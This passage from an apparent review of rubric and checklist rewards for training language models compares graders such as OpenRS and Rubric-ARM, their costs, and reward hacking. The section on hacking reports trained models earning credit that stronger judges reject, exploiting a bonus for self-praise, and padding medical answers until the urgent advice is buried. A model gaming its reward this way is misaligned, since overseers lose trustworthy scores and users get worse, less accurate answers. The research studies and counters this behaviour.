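| GRPO with Rubric-ARM | 81.0 | 34.8 | 56.2 | 44.8 |

Rubric-ARM did better on every measure, and here the improvement on constraints is at least as large as on chat. Much of its 22.7-point gain over the untrained student on plain AlpacaEval reflects longer answers, since the gain shrinks to 8.6 points when the benchmark corrects for length. The experiment includes neither a scalar reward model nor RLCF's checklists, so it shows only that training with one trained judge worked better than training with another.

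### Open Rubric System: criteria for each pair

Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM write a rubric from the request alone. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, argue that the request alone is not enough to predict which qualities will separate two particular answers. Their system, OpenRS, does not train the judge. The judge lists the differences between the two answers, writes weighted criteria about them, and compares the answers on each criterion, from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better). Ordinary code then computes s, the weighted average of these comparison scores, as RLCF does with its item scores.

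For the two answers to the hotel request, suppose the judge gives a weight of 60 to the conditions on the reviews and 40 to the summary. Answer A has slightly better reviews (+1) but no summary (−2). Its score against B is (60 − 80) / 100 = −0.2, so B wins narrowly.

During online training, OpenRS picks one answer in each group at random and compares the others with it. For a group of eight, this takes seven pairings instead of 28. The full reward adds the results of any verifier programs:

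R = s + γ Σ φ

where each φ is +1 if the answer passes a check and −1 if it fails, and γ sets how much the checks count.

A longer document, called a meta-rubric, contains the judge's instructions for writing criteria and for deciding which failures are unacceptable. OpenRS still uses preference data, because a search procedure edited this document to improve agreement with about 2,000 human-labelled pairs. The edits raised OpenRS's score on RewardBench 2 from 85.4 to 90.7. When the judge wrote the criteria from the request alone, without seeing the answers, the score fell to 86.2.

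OpenRS is also the best-documented case here of a large developer replacing a scalar reward model with criteria written during grading. Jia and colleagues work at Alibaba, and they trained an in-house model with 235 billion parameters on the same data with three rewards:

| Reward | IFEval | IFScale | EQ-Bench | JudgeMark-v2 | Chinese SimpleQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 82.3 | 54.8 | 82.2 | 43.8 | 78.9 | 68.4 |
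| OpenRS, scoring each answer alone | 82.7 | 56.2 | 81.6 | 49.4 | 77.2 | 69.4 |
| OpenRS, comparing pairs | 83.0 | 59.0 | 81.2 | 54.4 | 79.1 | 71.3 |

Nearly three-quarters of the average gain comes from JudgeMark-v2, a test of how well a model judges. Scores rose by 4.2 points on IFScale, a stress test of instruction following, but by only 0.7 on IFEval, and they fell by 1.0 on EQ-Bench. The paper does not name the scalar reward model or give its size. If it was much smaller than the 235-billion-parameter judge in OpenRS, some of the gain could come from the judge's larger size. The experiment also does not show that Alibaba has released a model trained this way.

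Scoring each answer alone produced only about a third of the average gain, which suggests that the comparison matters more than the rubric. *MatrixReward* (2026) similarly found that the trained model averaged 5.16 points lower on chat and writing benchmarks when the judge scored answers independently on each criterion than when it compared them in pairs.

Pairwise comparison can fail to separate similar answers, and this happens more often in training than on benchmarks. OpenRS judges every pair in both orders and declares a tie if the verdicts conflict. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, about 11% of comparisons on RewardBench 2 ended in ties. The share was higher during training, rising from about 30% to 45%, because answers from the same student resemble each other more than the benchmark's answers do.

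Jia and colleagues also tested graders on real user queries, for which human annotators had chosen the better of two answers. On questions, OpenRS agreed with the annotators 74.4% of the time, the new Llama-based Skywork model 64.0% and the old 27-billion-parameter one 56.1%. On writing tasks, the figures were 82.9%, 76.3% and 66.5%. These results, which the researchers treat as provisional, suggest that the new scalar model has closed roughly half the gap between the old one and OpenRS on both kinds of task.

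### Which graders notice constraints

Precise IF gives the most direct comparison of these graders on constraints:

| Grader | Precise IF |
|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters, 2024 | 37.5 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3-8B | 50.0 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 66.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, judging directly | 13.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with rubrics from GPT-4.1-mini | 42.5 |
| Rubric-RM | 34.4 |
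| Rubric-ARM | 41.9 |
| OpenRS, Qwen3-8B as judge | 26.9 |
| OpenRS, Qwen3-235B as judge | 73.5 |

The two Gemini rows show that a rubric helps a weak judge a great deal. But Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM do about as well as the old Skywork model and much worse than the new ones. Training Qwen3-8B as a scalar model on 26 million pairs also worked far better than prompting it to use OpenRS. Only the 235-billion-parameter judge beats the best scalar model.

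The scoring rules are stricter for OpenRS than for scalar models. A scalar model has to score the right answer highest of the four. OpenRS has to prefer the right answer to each of the other three in both orders, which a judge picking at random would do less than 2% of the time. This probably accounts for some of the gap at 8 billion parameters, but the 235-billion-parameter judge was scored under the same rule.

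These graders also don't use verifier programs, which a checklist could include. Short functions determined which Precise IF answers were correct, so a system that recognised each constraint and wrote a sound function for it would judge nearly all of them correctly. The test is therefore better evidence of how well language models check exact constraints than of how well a full checklist pipeline could.

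*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports the highest Precise IF score of these methods, 81.9, compared with 64.1 for Skywork in the paper's own test. But Skywork leads over three general benchmarks, with an average of 90.3. The learned rubrics averaged 87.2, the same judge without them 87.0, and Rubric-ARM 68.1. Rubric-ARM's criteria seem to have replaced judgments that a capable model would have made correctly without them. The learned rubrics were weakest on safety, where they scored 72.4 on RewardBench 2 and Skywork scored 96.7. RLCF's checklist scores were also weak on safety on the original RewardBench.

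## When the checklist score rises and the answers get worse

Researchers often recommend checklists as a protection against reward hacking. In their survey, Chen and colleagues argue that explicit, separately checkable criteria make a grader harder to game, and attribute part of this resistance to the decomposition itself. A second survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), argues that hacking often happens because a single number compresses too much, and that splitting it into criteria narrows the loopholes. This is plausible, since a confident tone might raise an answer's score under a scalar reward model but shouldn't help it pass an item that asks for exactly five negative hotel reviews.

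Scalar reward models certainly have this weakness. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller reward models to predict its preferences. When they trained a language model against one of the smaller reward models, its score from the large one rose at first and then fell. In reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed the formula

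R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point (it is the square root of the KL divergence), and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and moving any further makes the answers worse. A penalty for drifting had much the same effect as stopping earlier. DPO doesn't avoid the problem either: *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and related methods.

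### Mistakes about the best answers

Chen and colleagues support their case against scalar rewards with a theorem from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*. Suppose the true quality of the starting model's answers ranges evenly from 0 to 1. The grader's scores range evenly over the same interval, but may put the answers in the wrong order. If training maximises the score with a drift penalty of β, the trained model's average true quality is

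∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)]

where q(u) is the true quality of an answer that the grader scores u. Because of the factor e^(u/β), the result depends mostly on the answers with the highest scores. With β = 0.1, a perfect grader raises average quality from 0.50 to 0.90. A grader that reverses the order of the worse half of the answers does equally well, but one that reverses the better half reaches only 0.60.

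The proof applies to checklists as well as scalar reward models, because a checklist also produces a score. A checklist that can't rank good answers will fail in the same way. The theorem assumes that equally good answers always get equal scores, so it doesn't cover a grader that overrates a particular style, which is a more familiar kind of reward hacking.

Experiments in the same paper show that checklists have trouble telling good answers apart. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each request, and the researchers compared the rubric's rankings with GPT-4.1's own preferences. The two matched on 66.2% of answer pairs from a base model, but on only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger model. The researchers counted ties as errors, so the second figure doesn't mean the rubrics did worse than guessing. But ties are part of the problem, since two good answers that meet every item get the same score.

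To address this, Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 the two answers that scored highest under the current rubric, asked it to add items that distinguished them, and repeated the process. This raised agreement on the stronger pairs to between 48% and 49%. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on medical prompts. Its win rate against the standard Qwen3-8B was 21.7% with the original rubrics and 34.4% with rubrics refined on a varied set of strong answers. In longer runs, the model trained on the original rubrics peaked early and declined quickly, but with the refined rubrics the decline came late in training. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so these results may be more favourable than an independent judge's would be.

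### Credit that better judges refuse

A rubric reward can go wrong because the judge credits items that the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important, even if the judge is right about every item. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured these two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in other runs, about 19,800 science prompts, each with a weighted rubric. The judge that graded the rubric items for the reward was either GPT-4o-mini, chosen as a weak judge, or GPT-OSS-120B, chosen as a strong one. Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the trained model's answers on the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect training.

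The exploitation rate is the share of newly earned credit that the panel rejects:

exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

The sums cover every item for 300 test prompts, and w is the item's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the item now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel judges reject the item, and 0 otherwise. If the training judge newly credits three items with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the first, the rate is 5/10, or 50%. The measure is conservative because an item doesn't count as exploited if any panel judge accepts it.

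With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Making the student larger didn't help. Students with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% with the weak judge in medicine, and their rates rose by about 25 points.

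HealthBench scores, which were not used in training, show a similar difference. The medical student model trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then slipped to 27.7 by step 450. The one trained with the strong judge reached 31.9 and finished at 31.6. The weak judge's student still finished well above its starting score, so hacking had undone only part of the improvement.

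The exploitation rate is easy to misread for two reasons. First, it counts only new credits, so it can rise because the student is running out of genuine improvements, even if the judge makes no more mistakes. Second, the panel is not clearly better than the strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B. On answers labelled by medical experts, that judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's unanimous verdicts did (F1 scores of 80.2 and 80.5), while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. Some of the 15% to 21% may therefore be the panel's mistakes.

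The researchers used language models to sort 53,447 cases of rejected credit into three kinds:

- In 36.0% of cases, the judge credited an item with several parts when the answer met only some of them. For example, an item requires at least three things with an explanation of each, and the answer just names several.
- In 34.6%, the judge filled in something that the answer left unstated. An answer might make a recommendation without giving the reason that the item also requires.
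- In 29.4%, the judge checked too loosely. It might accept a related concept as if it were the one the item specified, or credit an answer for being on the right topic.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the types of mistake occurred in almost the same proportions. About a third of all the mistakes involved checklist items that joined separate conditions with "and". RLCF's checklist guidelines rule out such items, so writing items that follow the guidelines could prevent some of these mistakes without a better judge.

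Real judges have many biases, which makes it hard to trace the damage to any one of them. To isolate one, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to the reward in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One judge graded answers normally, and a second added 0.5 to the reward if the answer had a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. Ordinary training on medical rubrics raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

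The student started exploiting a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. On general instructions, it began exploiting a bonus for certain words around step 116 and a bonus for self-praise, which was initially more common in bad answers, around step 478. The bonus was as large as the normal score an answer needed to count as successful, so smaller natural biases might take longer to exploit.

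A developer who can't afford a frontier panel could watch for a different warning sign. Mahmoud and colleagues had the student write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how likely the student would be to write the same text without it:

Δ = average of [log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, rubric)]

where the average is per token. As Δ rises toward zero, the student needs the rubric less to write the answers it would write with it. In all four runs Δ closely tracked the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of it. The training judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so it gave no signal to stop.

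### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

A strong judge did not prevent failures caused by the rubric itself. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical model with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, then had a panel of three models compare the final version with the untrained model on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

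The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric, both on these prompts and on HealthBench's:

| Quality | Before training | After training | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
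| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Completeness improved, while conciseness, relevance, factual correctness and overall quality fell. Safety hardly changed.

The rubrics' contents may explain why. Items that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to items about avoiding errors or unwanted content, so the rubrics put little weight on what RLCF's universal item checks. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The share of safety disclaimers they included rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, while their score on the avoidance items fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

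Longer answers also contained more false claims. When the researchers compared checkpoints' answers to the same prompt, the answers that met more of the "include this" items tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of false claims was no higher. The student may have made more mistakes because it said more. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not test it by training on rubrics with more penalties.

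The judges without the rubric were not entirely neutral either. Their instructions were to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. That is sensible for medical advice, but it encourages them to mark down the kind of answer that training produced. The 78.4% might have been lower if the judges had simply been asked to choose the better answer.

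Judge quality still mattered. Using the strong judge instead of the weak one reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The researchers trained each of the four versions only once.

One way to deal with incomplete rubrics is to look for gaps before training. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to try to write a bad answer that passes every item, such as one that names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric so that the answer fails. Student models trained on the repaired rubrics had the best score in 13 of 15 comparisons on general benchmarks, including all those that controlled for length or style. The researchers consider this indirect evidence of less reward hacking.

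### Leaving out items at random

When a rubric never changes, the model being trained can earn credit for the same habit on thousands of prompts, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy "well organised". In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make such habits earn credit less reliably by randomly leaving out 30% or 50% of the rubric items at each training step. They scored all the answers in a GRPO group on the same remaining items, so the scores stayed comparable.

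On average, this doesn't change which answers score above the group, but it adds noise, and more of it when a lead depends on few items. If an answer leads its group by an amount cₖ on item k, and each item has a chance f of being left out, the variance of its total lead is

f(1 − f) Σ cₖ²

With f = 0.5, a one-point lead has a variance of 0.25 if it comes from a single item, but only 0.05 if it comes equally from five. Dropout should therefore slow broad improvement less than it slows the learning of tricks that satisfy one item. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation of their results.

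They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge for evaluation. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter student's score on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2 under the stronger judge around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for this student, and the share of items that the training judge credited but the stronger judge rejected:

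| Test | Items left out | Peak score | Average score, steps 400–600 | Credit rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| HealthBench-Hard | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| ResearchQA (science) | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| ResearchQA (science) | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. On ResearchQA, the student's score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The two peaks are close, so a developer who checked often with a better judge and stopped training at the peak would get most of the benefit without dropout. Dropout is more useful to someone who can't tell when the peak has passed, and it requires no extra calls to the judge.

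Results varied with model size and dropout rate. The 1.7-billion-parameter student gained nothing in medicine when half the items were left out, and leaving out 60% made the 8-billion-parameter student slightly worse. Overlapping items also weaken the method. If two items reward the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Removing similar items together raises this to 50%, and in the researchers' tests it further improved results in both subjects at every model size.

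These results are evidence that dropout reduces undeserved credit, but they don't show whether it helps when the rubric is incomplete, because the stronger judge also graded with rubrics.

### Items that must hold together

The way the reward combines checklist items can also cause reward hacking. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a model trained on medical rubrics that responded to "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters. The answer failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

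In the paper, coverage is the HealthBench score on detailed items for each case. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, kept out of training, such as whether the answer includes clear advice to seek emergency care. When the reward was a weighted sum of item verdicts, training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

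The researchers could see the incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. In a weighted sum, many easy additions can make up for a missing decision.

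Their alternative, ProRubric, sorts the items into two to five groups that match the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go next. A group counts only if the answer meets every item in it:

R = Σₖ Wₖ Πᵢ qᵢ / Σₖ Wₖ

Wₖ is the total weight of group k, and qᵢ is 1 if the answer meets item i in that group and 0 if it doesn't. In a group of three equally weighted items, a weighted sum adds a third of the group's weight for each item met. Under ProRubric, if the items are independent, meeting one adds an average of 81% of the group's weight when the answer has a 90% chance of meeting each of the others, but only 4% when that chance is 20%. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels the group's credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care.

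| Reward for the 4-billion-parameter model | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same items in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same items, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers barely helped, but grouping the same items recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. ProRubric recovered slightly more and also raised coverage. But appropriateness was still 17 points lower than before training, partly because ProRubric adds the groups' scores together, so a long answer can still make up for failing one group by doing well on another.

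A judge that read the whole checklist and gave a single overall rating did as well as ProRubric, consistent with the medical experiments of Gunjal and colleagues. This undermines the claim that splitting the evaluation into checklist items protects against hacking, because here scoring the items separately and adding the scores rewarded hacking.

ProRubric's groups may bring back a different problem, which is that the judge credits an item with several conditions when the answer meets only some of them. This was the most common judge mistake that Mahmoud and colleagues found, and each ProRubric group is such an item because the judge gives one verdict on the whole group.

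Ordinary finetuning on the answers released with the rubrics was surprisingly competitive, scoring 66.3 on appropriateness and about the same as ProRubric on HealthBench. But the finetuned model lost 5.7 points on medical exam questions, where ProRubric lost almost nothing, and 5.1 points on GPQA-Diamond, where ProRubric gained 2.8.

The damage from weighted sums also depends on the subject. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In science, even the two judges without rubrics disagreed about whether training had made the answers worse. One preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of comparisons and the other in 90.3%.

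### No test under equal conditions

These experiments show that students can hack checklist rewards, but not whether checklists are easier or harder to hack than reward models. In both the dropout experiments and Gao and colleagues' experiments with scalar reward models, quality rises and then falls as the training score climbs. But the students, tasks, graders and measures of true quality all differ, so the declines aren't comparable in size.

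*Chasing the Tail* comes closest to a direct comparison of rubrics and reward models. Zhang and colleagues found that a Bradley-Terry reward model did not guide the student any better when they added 5,000 answers from other models to training data containing 5,000 of the student's own. Rubrics, however, improved when GPT-4.1 refined them using strong answers from other models. The paper notes that other teams have trained good reward models on such answers with far more data, so the result suggests that rubrics make better use of a small dataset, not that they are harder to hack.

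No published study appears to have compared reward hacking with checklists and with reward models under equal conditions. Such a study would need to train two copies of the same model on the same prompts, one with each kind of grader, using graders of similar size and cost. Training would have to continue until the quality of both models' answers had peaked and begun to fall. People who had not seen the checklist would have to judge the answers at each stage.

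## What item-by-item grading costs

A checklist multiplies the work of grading. If a judge scores every item separately, the number of scores it produces is

scores = prompts × answers per prompt × items per checklist × samples per item

A scalar reward model reads each answer once and outputs one number, while RLCF's judge samples 25 scores for each checklist item and averages them. For one prompt with two answers and five items, the judge produces 250 scores and a reward model produces 2. The single-score judge in the same experiments produces 50, because it also averages 25 samples. If every checklist had five items, RLCF's 130,000 prompts would require 32.5 million scores from its judge, compared with 260,000 from a reward model.

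The difference in computation is smaller than these counts suggest, because RLCF's judge returns only a number and reads each prompt once for all 25 samples. It therefore reads ten prompts to produce the 250 scores. But the judge has 72 billion parameters, and the arithmetic needed to read a token grows roughly in proportion to a model's size. If all the texts are the same length, the judge needs about 13 times as much arithmetic to read ten as the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model needs to read two, and 45 times as much as ArmoRM needs to read two. RLCF's prompts also include long grading instructions, which widen the gap.

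### Thirty times as long as training

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* gives grading times on one machine with eight H100 processors:

| Samples per item | Hours of grading | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 256 |
| 5 | 40 | 320 |
| 10 | 72 | 576 |
| 25 | 92 | 736 |

Training a student model on the resulting pairs took about 3 hours, or 24 GPU-hours. Grading at the full setting took about 31 times as much GPU time.

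Drawing 25 samples instead of 3 produces about eight times as many scores, but it took less than three times as long. vLLM, the software that ran the judge, can process a prompt once and then generate several replies to it, so each extra sample requires generating only the few tokens of another number. A straight line through the first and last rows gives a fixed time of about 24 hours, plus about 2.7 hours per sample. But the line predicts 51 hours for the ten-sample run, which took 72, so something else must have affected the times too.

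Using fewer samples made little difference on IFEval and InFoBench. On FollowBench, the gains became less consistent with fewer than 25 samples, and scores fell markedly on content and situation constraints. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that a noisy score is usually good enough, but difficult or ambiguous constraints need a less noisy one.

If a judge's scores for the same answer and item have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two answers' averages has a standard error of 2.8 points with 25 samples, 6.3 with five and 8.2 with three. RLCF's filter probably makes this noise more harmful. It keeps the pairs with the largest difference on any one item, so noisier scores let in more pairs that differ only by chance. Five samples still seem a sensible default for a developer with limited hardware, since they cut grading time by more than half.

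### Was it the checklist or the extra computation?

RLCF's grader used far more compute than the graders it was compared with, which could explain some of RLCF's advantage. No published comparison appears to give checklists and reward models equal compute.

With five checklist items and three samples per item, RLCF draws 30 scores per pair of responses, fewer than the single-score judge's 50. Its InFoBench results barely changed with this reduced sampling, so its eight-point lead over the single-score judge on that benchmark can't come from drawing more scores. RLCF's judge still processed ten prompts per pair, however, compared with two for the single-score judge. On FollowBench, some of RLCF's lead may depend on the extra samples.

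A reward model could also use a larger compute budget to grade more answers. With the compute RLCF uses for its ten readings, Skywork could score about 27 answers to each prompt, and the student could train on the best and worst. Generating those answers would also take compute, though the student is only a tenth of the judge's size. The published comparison gave Skywork two answers per prompt, which suits a grader that needs a lot of compute for each score.

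### Checking the same items for less

Having the judge check all the items in one call reduces the number of tokens it must read. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) does this with an 8-billion-parameter judge trained to imitate a 32-billion-parameter one. If the instruction, answer and grading prompt take 1,000 tokens and each of five items takes 20, the judge reads 5,100 tokens in separate calls and 1,100 in a combined call. However, checking the items together strengthens the halo effect.

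Caching can save almost as much while keeping the verdicts separate. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, puts the shared text at the start of every judging prompt and the item at the end. The server stores its intermediate calculations for the shared text and reuses them for the next item. RLCF's prompt also puts the item last, so this method would suit it too.

Developers can store the checklists as well when they train on a fixed set of prompts. Gunjal and colleagues wrote their rubrics in advance, and Xu and colleagues reuse one rubric per example while Rubric-ARM's judge trains. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) is too pessimistic about such training when it describes writing a rubric for each request as an overhead that caching can't remove, and names *Rubrics as Rewards* and Rubric-ARM as examples. Only criteria that depend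 on the particular answers, as in OpenRS, have to be written each time. Writing is rarely the main expense, since CM2's checklists cost only about ten cents per dialogue even with GPT-5.

Verifier programs use almost no compute, but they save compute only where they replace the judge. RLCF averages the program's score with the judge's, so it still draws 25 judge samples on an item that a program has already checked. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sends each criterion to either a program or a judge, never both. It also restricts the model that writes the rubrics to programs that suit the task. Otherwise that model could restate a difficult judgment as a true-or-false claim and assign it to a program that can't check whether the claim is true.

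A more ambitious saving is to skip uninformative items. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* estimates how much each unjudged item would reveal about an answer's quality θ:

information = a²φ(u)² / [P(1 − P)], with u = a(θ − b) and P = Φ(u)

As before, a and b are the item's sharpness and difficulty. P is the chance of passing, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at u, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of u. With a = 1, an item's information is 0.64 if answers pass it half the time and 0.12 if they pass it 98% of the time. The method adds up each item's information over all the answers in the group, judges the item with the highest total, updates its quality estimates and repeats.

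Judging half the items this way kept the student's average score within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with every item judged. But the same paper's method scored 1.7 points above ordinary GRPO when it used every item, so judging only half lost nearly all of that improvement. The judge also has to grade the items one after another, which could slow training even though there are fewer calls.

### Smaller and faster judges

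*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of getting a verdict from a small Qwen3 model. The model can write its verdict, or the researchers can read off the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. They can also use a probe, a simple linear classifier that predicts the verdict from the model's internal state after it has processed the prompt, which leaves the language model unchanged.

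This table shows how well each method matched GPT-4o's verdicts on science rubrics. The measure is macro-F1, which counts "met" and "not met" equally:

| Judge size | Written verdict | Yes/no probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4 billion | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The smallest model in the table evidently contains much of the needed information, but its written output doesn't reliably reflect it. Using a probe on this model as the GRPO reward raised a student's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. Using an 8-billion-parameter judge with written verdicts raised the score to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much judging time.

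The comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on GPT-4o's labels (about 15,000 in the science training set) and the larger judge was not. It is still good evidence that checklist grading need not take much compute, since five readings by a 1.7-billion-parameter probe take about as much arithmetic as one reading by an 8-billion-parameter reward model. But the survey's claim that small judges save time without making the reward less faithful is too broad, because the same small model did badly when it wrote its verdicts.

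Judges that compare two answers also vary a great deal in speed. Liu and colleagues timed several on 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, and Xu and colleagues later added Rubric-ARM. The accuracy figures are averages over the ten tests of picking the better answer:

| Judge | Seconds for 100 samples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM-7B | 25.71 | 53.8 |
| Rubric-ARM | 33.50 | 74.8 |
| Rubric-RM | 130.77, later 105.12 | 70.1 |
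| RRM-7B | 203.40 | 57.8 |
| RM-R1-14B (DeepSeek version) | 382.02 | 71.7 |

Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM each run two 8-billion-parameter models, yet both are faster than the judges that reason at length before choosing. Rubric-ARM is about three times as fast as Rubric-RM, largely because it writes shorter rubrics. Rubric-ARM's time is harder to compare with JudgeLRM's, because Xu and colleagues copied JudgeLRM's time from the earlier paper. Rubric-RM ran 20% faster in the later test than in the earlier one, so JudgeLRM might also have run faster if it had been retested.

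Neither paper reports timings for a scalar reward model, which should be faster than a judge of similar size because it writes no text. In practice, Rubric-ARM takes more compute than the table suggests, because Xu and colleagues run it on each pair of answers in both orders. A majority vote of five judges raises its average accuracy only from 74.8 to 76.2.

### Paying for grades during training

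Offline grading only has to be done once. RLCF used 736 GPU-hours to produce graded pairs that a developer can reuse with different training settings or another student. Online training can reuse the checklists but not the grades, since every answer is new. The training hardware also sits idle if the grader is too slow. *Baichuan-M3* reduces this waiting by starting to grade each answer as soon as the model finishes it, while other training calculations continue.

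Rao and Callison-Burch report that judging cost about $12, at early 2026 prices, for a small online run. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with Autorubric on 321 AdvancedIF prompts, using Gemini 3 Flash for the item verdicts. Each of the 50 steps used 32 prompts with eight answers each, and the rubrics averaged 7.44 items, for a total of about 95,000 verdicts. Over five passes through the data, the judge graded 40 answers to each prompt, compared with two in RLCF.

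That works out to about 8,000 verdicts per dollar. When the same judge graded short chemistry answers without examples, 819 verdicts cost $0.51, or about 1,600 per dollar. At that rate, the training run would have cost about $59. Prompt caching may account for some of the difference. Long answers cost much more to grade, with only about 150 verdicts per dollar for reports from AI research tools.

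At the two cheaper rates, judging all 260,000 of RLCF's answers once on each of five checklist items would cost between $160 and $810. Much of RLCF's expense therefore came from its choice of judge and its repeated sampling, and a developer can change both and still use checklists.

The $12 run produced little lasting improvement. On 81 validation prompts, the average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at step 25, then fell to 0.629 by step 45. Half of the judging budget was spent on steps after the best checkpoint. The gain at step 25 is also uncertain, because Rao and Callison-Burch chose that checkpoint using the same 81 prompts. When GPT-5.4-mini graded fresh answers from the starting model and the step-25 checkpoint, the gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023, a difference between the models that could easily be due to chance. The number of perfect answers rose only from 25 to 26.

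### When a cheap judge is a false economy

Gemini 3 Flash cost about a sixth as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Rao and Callison-Burch used both to grade the research reports. The two judges ranked the three tools in the same order, but they agreed on only 78.5% of individual verdicts. In three-quarters of the disagreements, Gemini passed an item that Claude failed. Nobody checked which judge was right. A lenient judge can still rank finished systems correctly, because its mistakes may affect them all about equally. In training, however, the student can learn to produce the kinds of answer that the judge wrongly passes.

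A cheaper judge can lose the savings it offers if it grades less accurately. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as their cheaper training judge, and it agreed with the majority of a three-model panel on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of science verdicts. The more expensive GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% of both. In science, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited an item in 19.8% of its verdicts, compared with 5.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. The medical student model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked on HealthBench less than halfway through training, so more than half of the spending on grading came after the peak, as its score declined. Even its peak score was below the final score of the student trained with GPT-OSS-120B.

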